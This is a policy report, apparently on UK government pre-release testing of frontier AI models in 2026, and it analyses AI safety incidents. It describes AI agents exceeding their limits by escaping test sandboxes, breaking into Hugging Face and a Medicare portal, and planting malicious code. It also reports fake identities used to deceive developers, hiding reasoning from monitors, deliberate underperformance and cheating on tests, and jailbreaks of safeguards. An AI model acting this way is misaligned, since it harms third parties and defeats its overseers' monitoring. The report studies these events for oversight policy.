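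Zero Energy is a cyber range that simulates a company doing sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months building it and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The American security firm SpecterOps helped build the range, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, helped review its defences. In earlier ranges, AISI had planted a route for the attacker to find. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) explains that Zero Energy has no planted route, so a model must find its own.

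GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it completed; an infrastructure fault ended another early. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. A dozen runs are enough to show a real difference between the generations when the gap is that wide.

Repeated runs can't correct a flaw in the test, however, because every run contains the same error. In this test, AISI had set up a router wrongly, which gave the models a way to reach internal systems without first breaking through the company's outer machines. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that the models still had no passwords but started from further inside the network than AISI had intended. In the next version, AISI plans to test separate starting positions inside and outside the network.

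Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) lists other ways in which the range was easier than a real target. AISI had turned off one of Windows' main protections because it did not work properly in the simulation, and nobody was monitoring the network or responding to the attack. On the other hand, the models could have done better with a larger budget, a better scaffold or a human guide. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* also reports that the NCSC thought the range might be more secure than many live company networks. But the NCSC said the result did not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation.

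More realistic test conditions carry their own dangers. AISI ran Zero Energy without internet access. It had allowed access in runs the previous July, and its *Incident Report* disclosed that agents in those runs acted against real people and organisations.

A private firm's test of GPT-6 Astra shows that even ranking tasks by difficulty is hard. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found that success on its "Easy" challenges rose from 14 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 63 per cent for Astra, and on its "Hard" ones from 17 to 39 per cent. Sol did slightly better on the Hard challenges than on the Easy ones, and Astra did better on the Hard challenges than on the "Medium" ones, where it scored 30 per cent. Chance may explain some of this. Models may also find different tasks hard than human experts do, in which case a human ranking of tasks is an unreliable guide to which ability models will gain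 next.

### Testing and repairing the safeguards

When testers evaluate safeguards, they assume that the model could do harm. The 2025 work with Anthropic and OpenAI is the best-documented example of what companies do with the findings.

AISI and CAISI attacked successive versions of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, the filters that screened the inputs and outputs of Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. They found several kinds of weakness, including universal jailbreaks and attacks that a program could improve automatically. In *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security*, Whittaker writes that Anthropic rebuilt the architecture, improved particular filters, and revised how it monitors for misuse and responds to incidents.

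CAISI combined ordinary software flaws with a trick that hijacked the AI agent, and its trial attack on OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent worked about half the time. A tester who looked only at the model, or only at the software around it, would probably have missed the combination. AISI tested the protections against biological misuse in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 over several rounds. According to Whittaker, the testers could see in real time when a filter had detected them. OpenAI responded to the tests by changing the products, how it enforced its usage policies and how it trained its filters.

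Testers choose which attacks to try, but the developer decides how to fix the weaknesses they find. It may block the reported attack and leave similar ones open, so repeated rounds of testing are more useful than a single round. Even then, a successful attack proves that a weakness exists, while a week of failed attacks shows only that these testers did not find one in that time. In February 2026 AISI announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. A safeguard that had held against human testers could fail against such a tool even if the model had not changed.

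The chance that an attack succeeds also depends on how many attempts the attacker makes. OpenAI had the security company Gray Swan test how easily instructions hidden in web pages or files could hijack GPT-6 Astra. Gray Swan estimated that an attacker making 15 attempts per scenario would succeed 8.5 per cent of the time, against 27 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a large improvement, but an attacker who can make 15 attempts can probably make 1,500, which would raise the success rate.

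### From the findings to the launch

The developer decides under its own rules whether to release a model, as OpenAI did with Astra. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that, in the company's own testing, the model built an attack that escaped from a web browser and ran commands on the underlying computer. OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached the "Critical" level of cyber capability, a threshold the company had set itself. At that level, its rules required safeguards against malicious users and against unauthorised action by the model. OpenAI chose the safeguards and decided that they were good enough.

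AISI said in 2024 that it wanted to define in advance which test results would count as crossing a capability threshold. Without agreed thresholds, testers can report an alarming result that obliges nobody to take any particular action. The company and a minister may cite the same report and still disagree about whether the result is acceptable.

The public is the last to learn what a test found. AISI published its findings on GPT-6 Astra's behaviour on 28 September, 25 days after OpenAI's system card. Its findings on GPT-6.2 Astra came two weeks after OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). According to TRT Haber, the Prime Minister had seen the Zero Energy results before his statement on AI on 30 November. A delay gives a company time to repair a flaw before criminals read about it, but a hospital deciding whether to adopt the model at launch has only the developer's account.

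Companies also revise those accounts after launch. Six days after Astra's launch, OpenAI expanded its warning that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable. Later in September, it corrected health scores that a misconfigured test had distorted. On 29 September, it added an appendix on "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra. Less than a month after launch, Astra was thus part of a quite different product, and the AI Security Institute had named new tools and features as reasons to test a system again.

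The same model can produce different test results depending on how a company sets it up. In OpenAI's simulated workplaces, GPT-5.6 Sol caused unintended harm, such as an unauthorised payment, in 18.8 per cent of cases. The rate fell to 8 per cent when OpenAI gave the model written rules on when to ask the user first. A business that builds its own agent on the model might leave those rules out.

### When two tests disagree

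For its September findings, AISI gave GPT-6 Astra a simulated security exercise to see whether it would attack software outside the permitted scope without being asked. Astra completed a supply chain attack, planting harmful code in software that others rely on, in 29.2 per cent of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3 per cent and GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). Astra also invented false identities to deceive developers and posted comments from fake accounts to dispute accurate security reviews.

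The set-up was somewhat ambiguous. Astra often asked for permission and got an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement, which it sometimes treated as approval. Even after AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed, local systems were in scope, Astra occasionally carried out a complete attack on a simulated internet target. The ambiguous instructions therefore explain at most part of the behaviour.

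OpenAI's own tests had put the two models in the opposite order. The company gave them extremely hard hacking problems and left in the test software an easier but forbidden way to get the answer. GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the forbidden target in 55.4 per cent of runs, while Astra never did. The system card therefore describes Astra as better than Sol at staying within its authorised scope.

The most likely explanation for the disagreement is that the tests measured different things. A model may have learned to leave a test's own systems alone but not other people's software. Astra is also the more capable attacker, so it may complete attacks that Sol would have started and abandoned. Filters don't explain the disagreement, because both OpenAI and AISI had switched off the cyber safeguards. Whatever the reason, a government that had seen only one of these tests would have drawn the wrong conclusion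 about which model was safer in general.

OpenAI also has broader evidence from a simulation built from more than 54,000 of its employees' coding tasks, in which Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. The sample is large and the tasks are realistic, but some of the fall in flags may have occurred because Astra reveals less in its written reasoning. OpenAI identified misbehaviour by examining that reasoning, and it found that Astra is less likely than Sol to put incriminating information there.

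AISI considered simulation awareness the main limit on its findings, because Astra may have behaved differently after noticing signs that its surroundings were not real. This might bias results in either direction, since a model might behave well because it believes it is being tested, or attack freely because it believes nothing is at stake. Convincing simulations are hard to build. In April 2026, AISI reported that an agent confined to a sealed test environment had worked out the institute's name and the identity of one of its human operators, despite precautions.

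A model might also deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous abilities. OpenAI found that Astra could do this without being detected when researchers pushed it to evade their monitors. OpenAI did not claim that Astra does this unprompted, but the finding weakens a tester's confidence in a low score. High scores can mislead too, because models can cheat. In July 2026 AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so its staff have to read the record of a run before they accept that a model solved the task.

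### What a law could improve

A law could give testers more time by setting a minimum period between access and release, long enough for the slower kinds of test, and restarting that period if the developer changed the model substantially. It could also specify the access, such as a helpful-only version and control over the filters, so that testers could tell whether a low score meant the model was unable or unwilling. And it could require information that only the developer has, including its internal test results, which checkpoint it plans to release and what it has changed since the test. Developers have supplied much of this voluntarily in their better collaborations, so it is feasible.

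Legislation cannot give testers a method for finding the upper limit of a model's capabilities, or for building a simulation that a model will reliably mistake for reality. Parliament could pay for 3,000 runs instead of ten, which would reduce the statistical uncertainty but would not fix a misconfigured router or a missing scenario. If a statute required developers to prove a model safe before release, neither the developer nor AISI could currently supply that proof, and officials would have to block every frontier model or accept weaker evidence as proof. Officials could now enforce a narrower duty, which would require the developer to give testers a specified model for a specified time and to account in writing for what it does about the findings.

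## How far developers have kept to voluntary testing and safety commitments

Whether such a duty is needed depends partly on how developers have behaved without one. The public record is limited, because the government doesn't publish a list of the models AISI has tested. Most of what is known comes from ministers' answers, company documents and leaks.

When AISI doesn't get a model in time, the remedy depends on the cause. A developer may refuse, agree but deliver late, or send a version that testers can't learn much from, or another government may tell it to wait. A legal power to demand models would deal with a refusal, and a deadline would deal with lateness, but neither would do much about an instruction from Washington. A developer may also keep sharing its models but withdraw a promise about what it will do if they prove dangerous.

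### The complaints of 2024

In April 2024, five months after the Bletchley Park summit, Politico reported, citing four people close to the matter, that OpenAI and Meta were about to release new models and that neither had let the UK's AI Safety Institute test them first. Anthropic had released models in March, also without giving the institute early access. Its co-founder Jack Clark told Politico that the company was working with the institute on how to do such tests, but called pre-deployment testing "a nice idea but very difficult to implement". Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, objected to companies "jumping through hoops" in every jurisdiction and said Meta's main relationship was with the American institute.

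Anthropic's difficulty was practical, and the company soon overcame it. AISI tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet before the model's release that June. Clegg objected to having a separate British test at all, so AISI could not have satisfied him by hiring more staff or working faster.

In May 2024 the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee called on the next government to name any developers that had refused to give the institute access to their models, and to report their reasons. The committee had not established that any developer had refused, and its warning that a lack of access would undermine the institute's mission began with "If true", as Computer Weekly reported. It regarded a refusal as a breach of what companies had agreed at Bletchley, but this is doubtful because the public summary of that agreement did not clearly commit any company to submit its future models.

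### What ministers claimed by July 2026

Access to models before release had improved a good deal by 2026. On 20 May a minister told the Commons that AISI was one of the only labs in the world to have "engaged with" all the frontier companies before they deployed their models. "Engaged with" could mean anything from a meeting to a full test. On 16 June a minister told the Lords, more specifically, that AISI was one of a handful of organisations with access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models before their release. Westminster Brief reports both statements.

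The broadest claim came from Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, who told the Business and Trade Committee on 8 July that AISI had evaluated "all the core frontier models" among the recent releases of Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI (*Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce*, 2026). He was responding to Charlie Maynard, an MP on the committee, who had suggested that AISI was not testing any of the leading models. Narayan didn't define "core", and he said he did not know about the first generation of models. He added that no other country outside the United States had such access, and that to his knowledge none had obtained it by statute.

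Maynard then questioned the extent of AISI's access. He said AISI had been unable to verify that the final configuration of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was effective, and that a shortened testing period had produced only interim results for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Narayan disputed this, pointing to mentions of AISI's tests in the companies' safety documents, and offered the committee further detail. Both men could be right, because a company can truthfully report that AISI tested its model even if the testers never saw the final version or ran out of time. If Maynard was right, a law would have to specify which version AISI receives and how long it has to test it, since AISI did receive these models and a right to receive them would not have helped by itself.

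The committee also had trouble questioning AISI directly. On 7 September its chair, Liam Byrne, wrote to the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, complaining that AISI had taken almost two months to answer a meeting request and had then proposed a date in a parliamentary recess (Byrne, 2026, *Business and Trade Committee meeting*). Parliament has no other independent way to check the minister's account, because AISI, the government and the companies hold the details.

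### The interruption of autumn 2026

The American government had already restricted foreign access to Anthropic's models once that year. In June it imposed export controls on Fable and Mythos days after their release, and Anthropic disabled both for everyone, according to iTnews' *Security leaders say lift export controls for Anthropic's Mythos-class models*. A research paper on a way around the models' safeguards had prompted the controls. Anthropic had shown the paper to Katie Moussouris, a security expert, who thought the controls were misguided. When Fable 5 refused to review some code for security issues, the researchers asked it to fix the code instead, then manually turned its output into scripts that tested the fixes. Defenders make such requests all the time, and she argued that a model unable to answer them would be worse at fixing bugs. She was one of 42 people who asked the Commerce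 Secretary and the National Cyber Director to lift the controls.

AISI had received both models before release, so the June controls did not stop that work, but the next restriction did affect it. On 1 September Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1, a model with relaxed safeguards for approved partners, and gave it only to American organisations. IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* called this the first time AISI had been left out of pre-release testing of an Anthropic model, which is true only for the period after the spring of 2024.

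De Zoete confirmed the gap in a letter to Byrne's committee that month. He wrote that Anthropic had made clear at the launch that "no organisations outside of the US had access to the model", as quoted in The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*. He also pointed out that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. According to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*, he wrote that AISI's relationships with developers allowed it to test "a range of models" that represented jumps in capability. That claim was more modest than the one Narayan made in July.

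The Financial Times reported that some Whitehall officials suspected the American government had asked Anthropic to hold the model back, although nobody had confirmed it. Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, a Russian-language summary of that report, quotes a British government source who feared this was the start of a trend in which AISI would no longer receive the most advanced models. The Cabinet Office had ordered an urgent assessment of that risk in August, before Mythos 5.1 came out.

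On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until the American government had reviewed them. Politico cited a person familiar with the matter and a senior administration official (CNA, *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers*). A British official then confirmed the report to Bloomberg (Business Standard, *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*). OpenAI and Anthropic declined to comment.

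AISI's director confirmed that the institute did not have Mythos 5.1. The evidence for the White House request comes from unnamed officials in two governments, and is strong but falls short of an admission by either. The claim that Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 because of the request is an inference, though it fits Anthropic's statement at the launch that it was coordinating with the American government to widen access to foreign partners. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, counted two occasions within a month on which Anthropic had declined to submit a model, but the coverage identifies only Mythos 5.1. It identifies no model that OpenAI withheld.

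If the White House did ask Anthropic to keep its models from AISI, the company had strong reasons to agree. The Pentagon had designated it a supply chain risk in March after it refused to lower its guardrails on autonomous weapons, and two lawsuits were still unresolved in May, according to *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* in Tom's Hardware. Politico described the choice as keeping models from AISI or risking the White House's anger, according to *Ο Λευκός Οίκος ζήτησε από τις OpenAI και Anthropic να μην διαθέσουν* on the Greek news site enikos.gr. A British legal power to require access to models would have made that choice harder for Anthropic without removing the American pressure.

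On 12 October Narayan announced that AISI was evaluating the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Infosecurity Magazine reported that testing had "resumed". LBC's *AI breach of UK cyber defences ‘likely, if not inevitable’, minister warns* said a White House ban had been reversed after lobbying by Narayan. Narayan himself spoke more carefully of working with the American government and the labs to "retain" access. The Indian Express noted that ministers have never confirmed that AISI lost access more widely.

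Gemini 4 Argon is weak evidence of a reversal, because it comes from Google and the reported request went to OpenAI and Anthropic. Google had already announced the model and planned to offer it to a vetted group of security experts, so AISI may not have been the first outsider to use it. Asked about access, Narayan offered a prediction, saying he was confident that "we will be able to test the latest generation of models". AISI's tests of a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra, published on 1 December, showed that AISI did have early access at OpenAI. The October announcement left open whether AISI ever received Mythos 5.1.

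The length of the interruption is therefore also uncertain. Cavanaugh and Camilleri's figure of 17 days roughly matches the time between Politico's report and Narayan's announcement. The gap was at least 41 days if counted from the launch of Mythos 5.1. Narayan did not claim the problem was over for good, and said a country that relies on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

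### What the American review consisted of

The American government has not published an account of the review, so its content has to be inferred. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cyber security. The official who spoke to Politico said the White House wanted to review the models and take steps to secure American systems before partners received the models. This suggests that the review was partly meant to give defenders time to use a new model to find and repair weaknesses in American networks before anyone abroad had it.

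An earlier plan suggests who might have taken part. In May, the New York Times reported an option under which the National Security Agency, the National Cyber Director and the director of national intelligence would oversee reviews of new models (Hatheway, 2026, *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*). These reviews would not necessarily block a release. The 30-day preview under President Trump's June order ends when the model comes out, so it can't explain why a foreign tester would still be waiting weeks after a launch.

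Nobody outside the government and the companies knows which agency examined Mythos 5.1, what tests it ran or whether a model could fail them. The official said that having American testers review a model first was "our policy with every new frontier model". But AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before its release, so either American testers had already finished reviewing it or the government did not apply the policy consistently.

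CAISI may have carried out some of the work. Chris Fall became its director after Collin Burns was pushed out four days into the job. Tom's Hardware linked the removal to White House concern about Burns's ties to Anthropic. British officials therefore had to wait for a process whose rules they could not read, run by a government in a dispute with one of the companies involved.

### The other developers

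The public evidence about AISI's early access is concentrated on three companies.

| Developer | Early access for AISI on the public record | Known gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 3; recent "core" models as of July 2026 | Timing of access to Gemini 4 Argon unclear |
| OpenAI | Recent "core" models as of July 2026; GPT-6 Astra; GPT-6.2 Astra | Reportedly none in April 2024; an MP questioned the depth of the GPT-5.5 test |
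| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet; Mythos and Fable | None in April 2024; Mythos 5.1 |
| Meta | No model named | Reportedly none in April 2024 |
| xAI and Microsoft | No model named | Both agreed to American testing in May 2026 |
| Mistral | No model named | No public explanation |
| DeepSeek and other Chinese developers | No model named | Many release open weights |

A company with an empty entry may have refused to share a model, shared one privately, or never been asked. When a parliamentarian asked about xAI and Meta in January 2026, the government declined to answer, a policy that protects companies that cooperate privately as well as any that don't cooperate.

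Even among American labs, participation in the government's voluntary tests appears incomplete. Tom's Hardware reported in May that every major American frontier lab now took part, but the five companies it listed did not include Meta.

It may be unrealistic to expect Chinese developers to give testers access before release. Narayan told MPs that Britain had no statutory power over openly available Chinese models and would have to make its own systems more resilient. Testers can download an open-weight model without permission once it is released, as CAISI did when it evaluated DeepSeek's models in 2025, but they then learn about its dangers at the same time as everyone else.

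### The promises made in Seoul

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, among them Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, xAI, Mistral and the Chinese developer Zhipu. Others joined later. Each company promised to publish a safety framework that set thresholds for severe risk by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if safeguards could not keep its risks below those thresholds.

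The companies also promised to report publicly on how they were carrying this out, with exceptions for dangerous information and some commercial secrets. They agreed to explain what part outsiders, including governments, played in assessing the risks, "if at all", so a company could keep every Seoul commitment without giving AISI any of its models.

Google's release of Gemini 2.5 Pro led to a dispute over whether it had kept the reporting promise. The company made an experimental version available on 25 March 2025 without a model card, the document in which a developer describes a model's abilities, limits and safety tests. It published a short card in April and a fuller one later that month. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, that accused Google of breaking the Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was meeting the commitments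 and that outside testers, including AISI, had checked the model.

The dispute was over a gap in the commitments, which set no deadline for publishing test results and don't specify whether an "experimental" version counts as a release. Google's critics had the stronger case on substance, since the public was already using the model and could not read what the company had found. But a regulator would have struggled to prove a breach. A rule requiring developers to publish results on the day the public first gets access would fix this delay in disclosure without giving a regulator any power over the model itself.

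Google has since published much more. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, thezvi counted 14 pages in that model's card and 217 in its safety report, and welcomed the approach. But he could not work out what some of the scores meant, and he found comparisons that switched between older Gemini models so that Argon always came out ahead. According to the card, red-team results "satisfied required launch thresholds", but an outsider can learn little from this about how demanding those thresholds were.

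### Two attempts to score compliance

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 16 companies on the eight commitments they had made to the Biden administration from 2023 onwards. It used a detailed rubric for each commitment and gave credit only for publicly disclosed behaviour. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and the average was 53 per cent.

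Companies scored worst on the promise to protect model weights, the files that make up a trained model, from theft. The average was 17 per cent, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero, so the other five must have averaged a little over 50 per cent. A zero means that the researchers found no public evidence of such protection. A company might have excellent security but keep it private to avoid helping thieves. The study is therefore better evidence that outsiders can't verify these promises than that companies have broken them.

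*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed the 12 frameworks that companies had published following the Seoul summit. It used 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries where failures can kill people. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it assigns responsibility for them. Scores ranged from 8 to 35 per cent. A framework that combined the best practices from all 12 would have scored 52 per cent.

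These scores are low partly because the standard is demanding. They also rate only the written frameworks, so a company could score highly while ignoring its own. The 52 per cent figure is more informative because it shows that companies could improve their frameworks a good deal by copying one another, without waiting for new science. The researchers also found that companies generally failed to specify the capability thresholds at which they would pause development, although stopping was the most serious promise they had made in Seoul.

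A Commons committee reached a similar conclusion from its hearings. The Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill* reports that developers told MPs they would not release unsafe models, but that they apply different thresholds and judge for themselves whether they have met them. Two companies could therefore both keep this promise while releasing models with very different levels of risk.

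### Anthropic's pause pledge

Anthropic had been unusual in promising, in its Responsible Scaling Policy, to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. It replaced the policy in February 2026. Semafor and the newsletter Transformer reported that under the new version Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The company also added regular risk reports and published safety plans.

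The argument for the change is that a careful developer that stops alone leaves the frontier to less careful ones and loses its influence over them. The worry is reasonable, but it applies exactly when keeping a pledge to pause would put a company at a disadvantage. A promise to stop only when comfortably ahead gives the public little protection in a close race. It is also hard to reconcile with the Seoul commitments, which contain no exception for competition.

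Anthropic made the change openly, so outsiders could read and criticise the new policy, but they could not hold the company to the old one. A legal power for AISI to access models would not have saved the pledge, because Anthropic could have provided every model on time and still dropped it. Only a duty that the company could not rewrite would have preserved it.

The newest American commitment is less demanding than earlier ones. In September, leading developers signed a 308-word White House accord that commits them to follow safety protocols and set up internal teams to monitor their own progress, AP reported. David Robinson, the former OpenAI safety leader, called it "no substitute for hard law".

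### Pauses and withheld releases

Companies have also withheld models when no law required it. In April 2026 Anthropic offered Mythos Preview only to selected partners because of the model's cyber abilities. Hatheway accepts that many regard this decision as responsible, but she objects to a system in which public safety depends on which chief executive is in charge.

OpenAI went further that summer, announcing on 18 August that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it meant to deploy. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. In September, an agent in another training run bypassed network restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and then paused all other training, testing and use with tools for its most capable models. Anthropic had also suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks that summer, and Mark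 Zuckerberg said that Meta had delayed a model in its Muse series over safety and security concerns.

These decisions were expensive. Training runs occupy costly computers, and OpenAI's competitor Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in the same month as OpenAI's second pause. The decisions are good evidence that commercial pressure does not always override safety concerns. However, OpenAI paused only after its agents had already broken into Hugging Face or escaped their restrictions, so the pauses limited further harm but did not prevent the first failure.

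The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra is stronger evidence for the voluntary system. OpenAI dropped the model's planned October release because, in internal tests, it did not reliably stay within the scope it had been authorised to work in, Reuters reported, citing the Wall Street Journal. A regulator would want a developer to cancel a launch when it finds a dangerous fault like this.

OpenAI set the standard that GPT-6.1 failed, ran the tests and decided the consequences of failing. By mid-November it had released the model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, again on its own judgement. If OpenAI had decided in September that the fault was acceptable, no British law would have required it to tell AISI the test results.

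## What the incidents of 2026 show about testing at the point of release

A check at release suits dangers that begin when the public gets access, such as the fault in GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI found before any customer could use the model. But in the main incidents of 2026, AI agents got into other organisations' computers while developers or testers were running them in private. OpenAI never intended to release the model that did most to cause the worst of these incidents.

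### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well models can find and exploit security flaws. It had switched off the filters that block hacking and confined the agents to a sealed environment, where each should have worked alone. The agents found a way onto the internet and began leaving messages for one another. From 11 July they broke into Hugging Face, looking for material that would help them pass the test. They ran their own code on 41 of its production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

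GPT-5.6 Sol was involved in the incident, but an internal research model carried out most of it. OpenAI (2026) described the internal model as a prototype that the company had never meant to release, and deactivated it afterwards.

The trouble had begun during training. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates the first message between agents to 12 May and the first unauthorised internet access to 26 May. An internal team saw signs of both in late May. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, but on-call staff decided that the test could continue, Axios reported. In early July the agents overloaded an internal service. A security team investigated and rebuilt the service, and OpenAI resumed its cyber tests. The people leading that response did not know about the agents' message board. OpenAI therefore had three chances to investigate further before the break-in,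 none of them connected to a release.

Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion itself. It announced the attack on 16 July, before OpenAI knew its own agents were responsible. Three days later, an alert about OpenAI's systems led the company to the agents. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI then asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and learned that Hugging Face already had.

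Much of this history depends on OpenAI's own account. METR's independent review focused on 7 to 13 July and did not establish when OpenAI first knew what the agents were doing, as MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* points out.

### Anthropic, Meta, AISI and the Medicare portal

OpenAI's announcement on 21 July prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models had reached the internet from the test environments of outside firms and gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. The earliest case dated from April, so evidence of it had been in Anthropic's records for about three months before the company found it. According to Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies*, Anthropic began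 its review on 23 July, had identified all three incidents by the next day and told the organisations on 27 July.

Meta disclosed a similar case on 6 August. The security firm Irregular was testing a Meta model when a configuration error let the model reach the internet, where it exploited a weakness in an outside service, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026).

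AISI had an incident of its own between 25 and 28 July, when it ran a cyber exercise 122 times with seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of the actions and GPT-5.6 Sol for the other two. AISI found that, in the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to pressure its volunteer maintainer. The maintainer refused the code.

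AISI's staff stopped the runs within an hour of the first alert, but that alert came from general security monitoring because nobody had set up a system to watch the runs as they happened. A second independent tester reported further cases on 4 August, the day AISI published its findings, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

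The slowest disclosure concerned a breach in Australia. On 18 June an OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on documents tabled in the Australian parliament, says the agent was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of a public model. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August. On 10 September OpenAI emailed a public inbox at Services Australia, which runs the portal. OpenAI told Services Australia it had found no evidence that the agent saw patient records.

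Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) puts the delay between the breach and OpenAI's email at 84 days. OpenAI said it had wanted to finish its investigation first, but conceded that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. The government was slow too. Services Australia read the email the day after OpenAI sent it and took the portal offline on 15 September, but the Prime Minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute did not hear about the breach until 19 September.

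About 55 of those days passed before OpenAI recorded the breach, and 29 more before it sent the email. A legal duty to report incidents could have shortened only the 29-day delay, unless it also made the company look for breaches.

The Medicare breach was one of many that OpenAI found when it reviewed its past training and tests. By 25 September it had notified dozens of third parties about harmful or unexpected activity by its models. Press reports named the US Department of Commerce, which houses CAISI, among those affected, according to MeriTalk's *OpenAI Notifies Dozens of Third Parties About ‘Misaligned’ AI Model Activity*.

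### When each incident happened

The table sets out the five main cases. The 12-day limit for Hugging Face runs from the start of the break-in to 23 July, when *White House monitoring after OpenAI models escaped containment* (Revell, 2026) reported that the White House was following the incident. The last column is a judgement, and it is firmest for Hugging Face.

| Incident | Stage | Who found it | Time until a government knew | Could a government test before release have prevented it? |
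|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents at Hugging Face, July | Internal testing, after warning signs in training | Hugging Face; OpenAI then traced it to its own agents | At most 12 days | No. OpenAI never planned to release the main model |
| AISI's runs, July | Government testing | AISI | Up to 3 days, as AISI is part of government | No. AISI had already had early access to Mythos 5 |
| Claude models at three organisations, from April | Testing in outside firms' environments | Anthropic, in a review of old runs | Unclear; public after three to four months | Unlikely. The breaches happened during testing |
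| Meta model, disclosed in August | Testing by an outside firm | Unclear | Unclear | Unlikely. The breach happened during testing |
| OpenAI agent in the Medicare portal, June | Training or internal testing | OpenAI, by 12 August | 84 days | Unlikely. The agent was running inside OpenAI |

None of these incidents happened in public use. A law that applied only when a company released a model would never have covered the research model behind the Hugging Face attack, however strict the tests it required. The company could have kept using that model for years without deciding whether to release it.

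Accurately testing a model's abilities also does not restrict how the model uses them. When OpenAI announced the Hugging Face incident, it cited an evaluation in which AISI had found GPT-5.6 Sol increasingly able to carry out long cyber operations. AISI had measured this ability correctly, but OpenAI still had to keep the model from using it against outsiders.

Mythos 5 is a harder case for supporters of release tests, because AISI had access to it before its release in June, yet in July the model's agents behaved in ways AISI had not anticipated. A longer test in June might have brought out this behaviour, especially if the MP Charlie Maynard was right that AISI had only interim results when the model was released. But during that test the agents might have attacked the same kinds of target a month earlier, because AISI did not yet have the controls it introduced after July.

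Testing itself creates danger, because testers give models very hard tasks with the safeguards off. OpenAI's models had never correctly solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. Those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that the agents discussed on their message board during the Hugging Face incident. AISI had also worded some prompts wrongly, which led an agent to believe it could not succeed without going beyond its instructions. AISI noted that this was only part of the explanation, since agents sometimes behaved the same way when they had what they needed.

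A law that required more tests before release would therefore lead to more runs of this kind. It would need to set standards for how testers contain a model and apply them to AISI as well as to companies and the firms they hire.

Better supervision during the July tests would probably have done more than another test at release. OpenAI already had a system that reads agents' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but it was not running on these evaluations. OpenAI later calculated that the system's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. An outside inspector at the company in June could have asked why its riskiest tests had less monitoring than its ordinary work. Under rules that it wrote and can change, OpenAI now requires this monitoring for all training and evaluation in which its strongest models use tools, and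 expects staff to pause the activity that triggered an alert of the highest severity if they can't rule out a real problem within 30 minutes.

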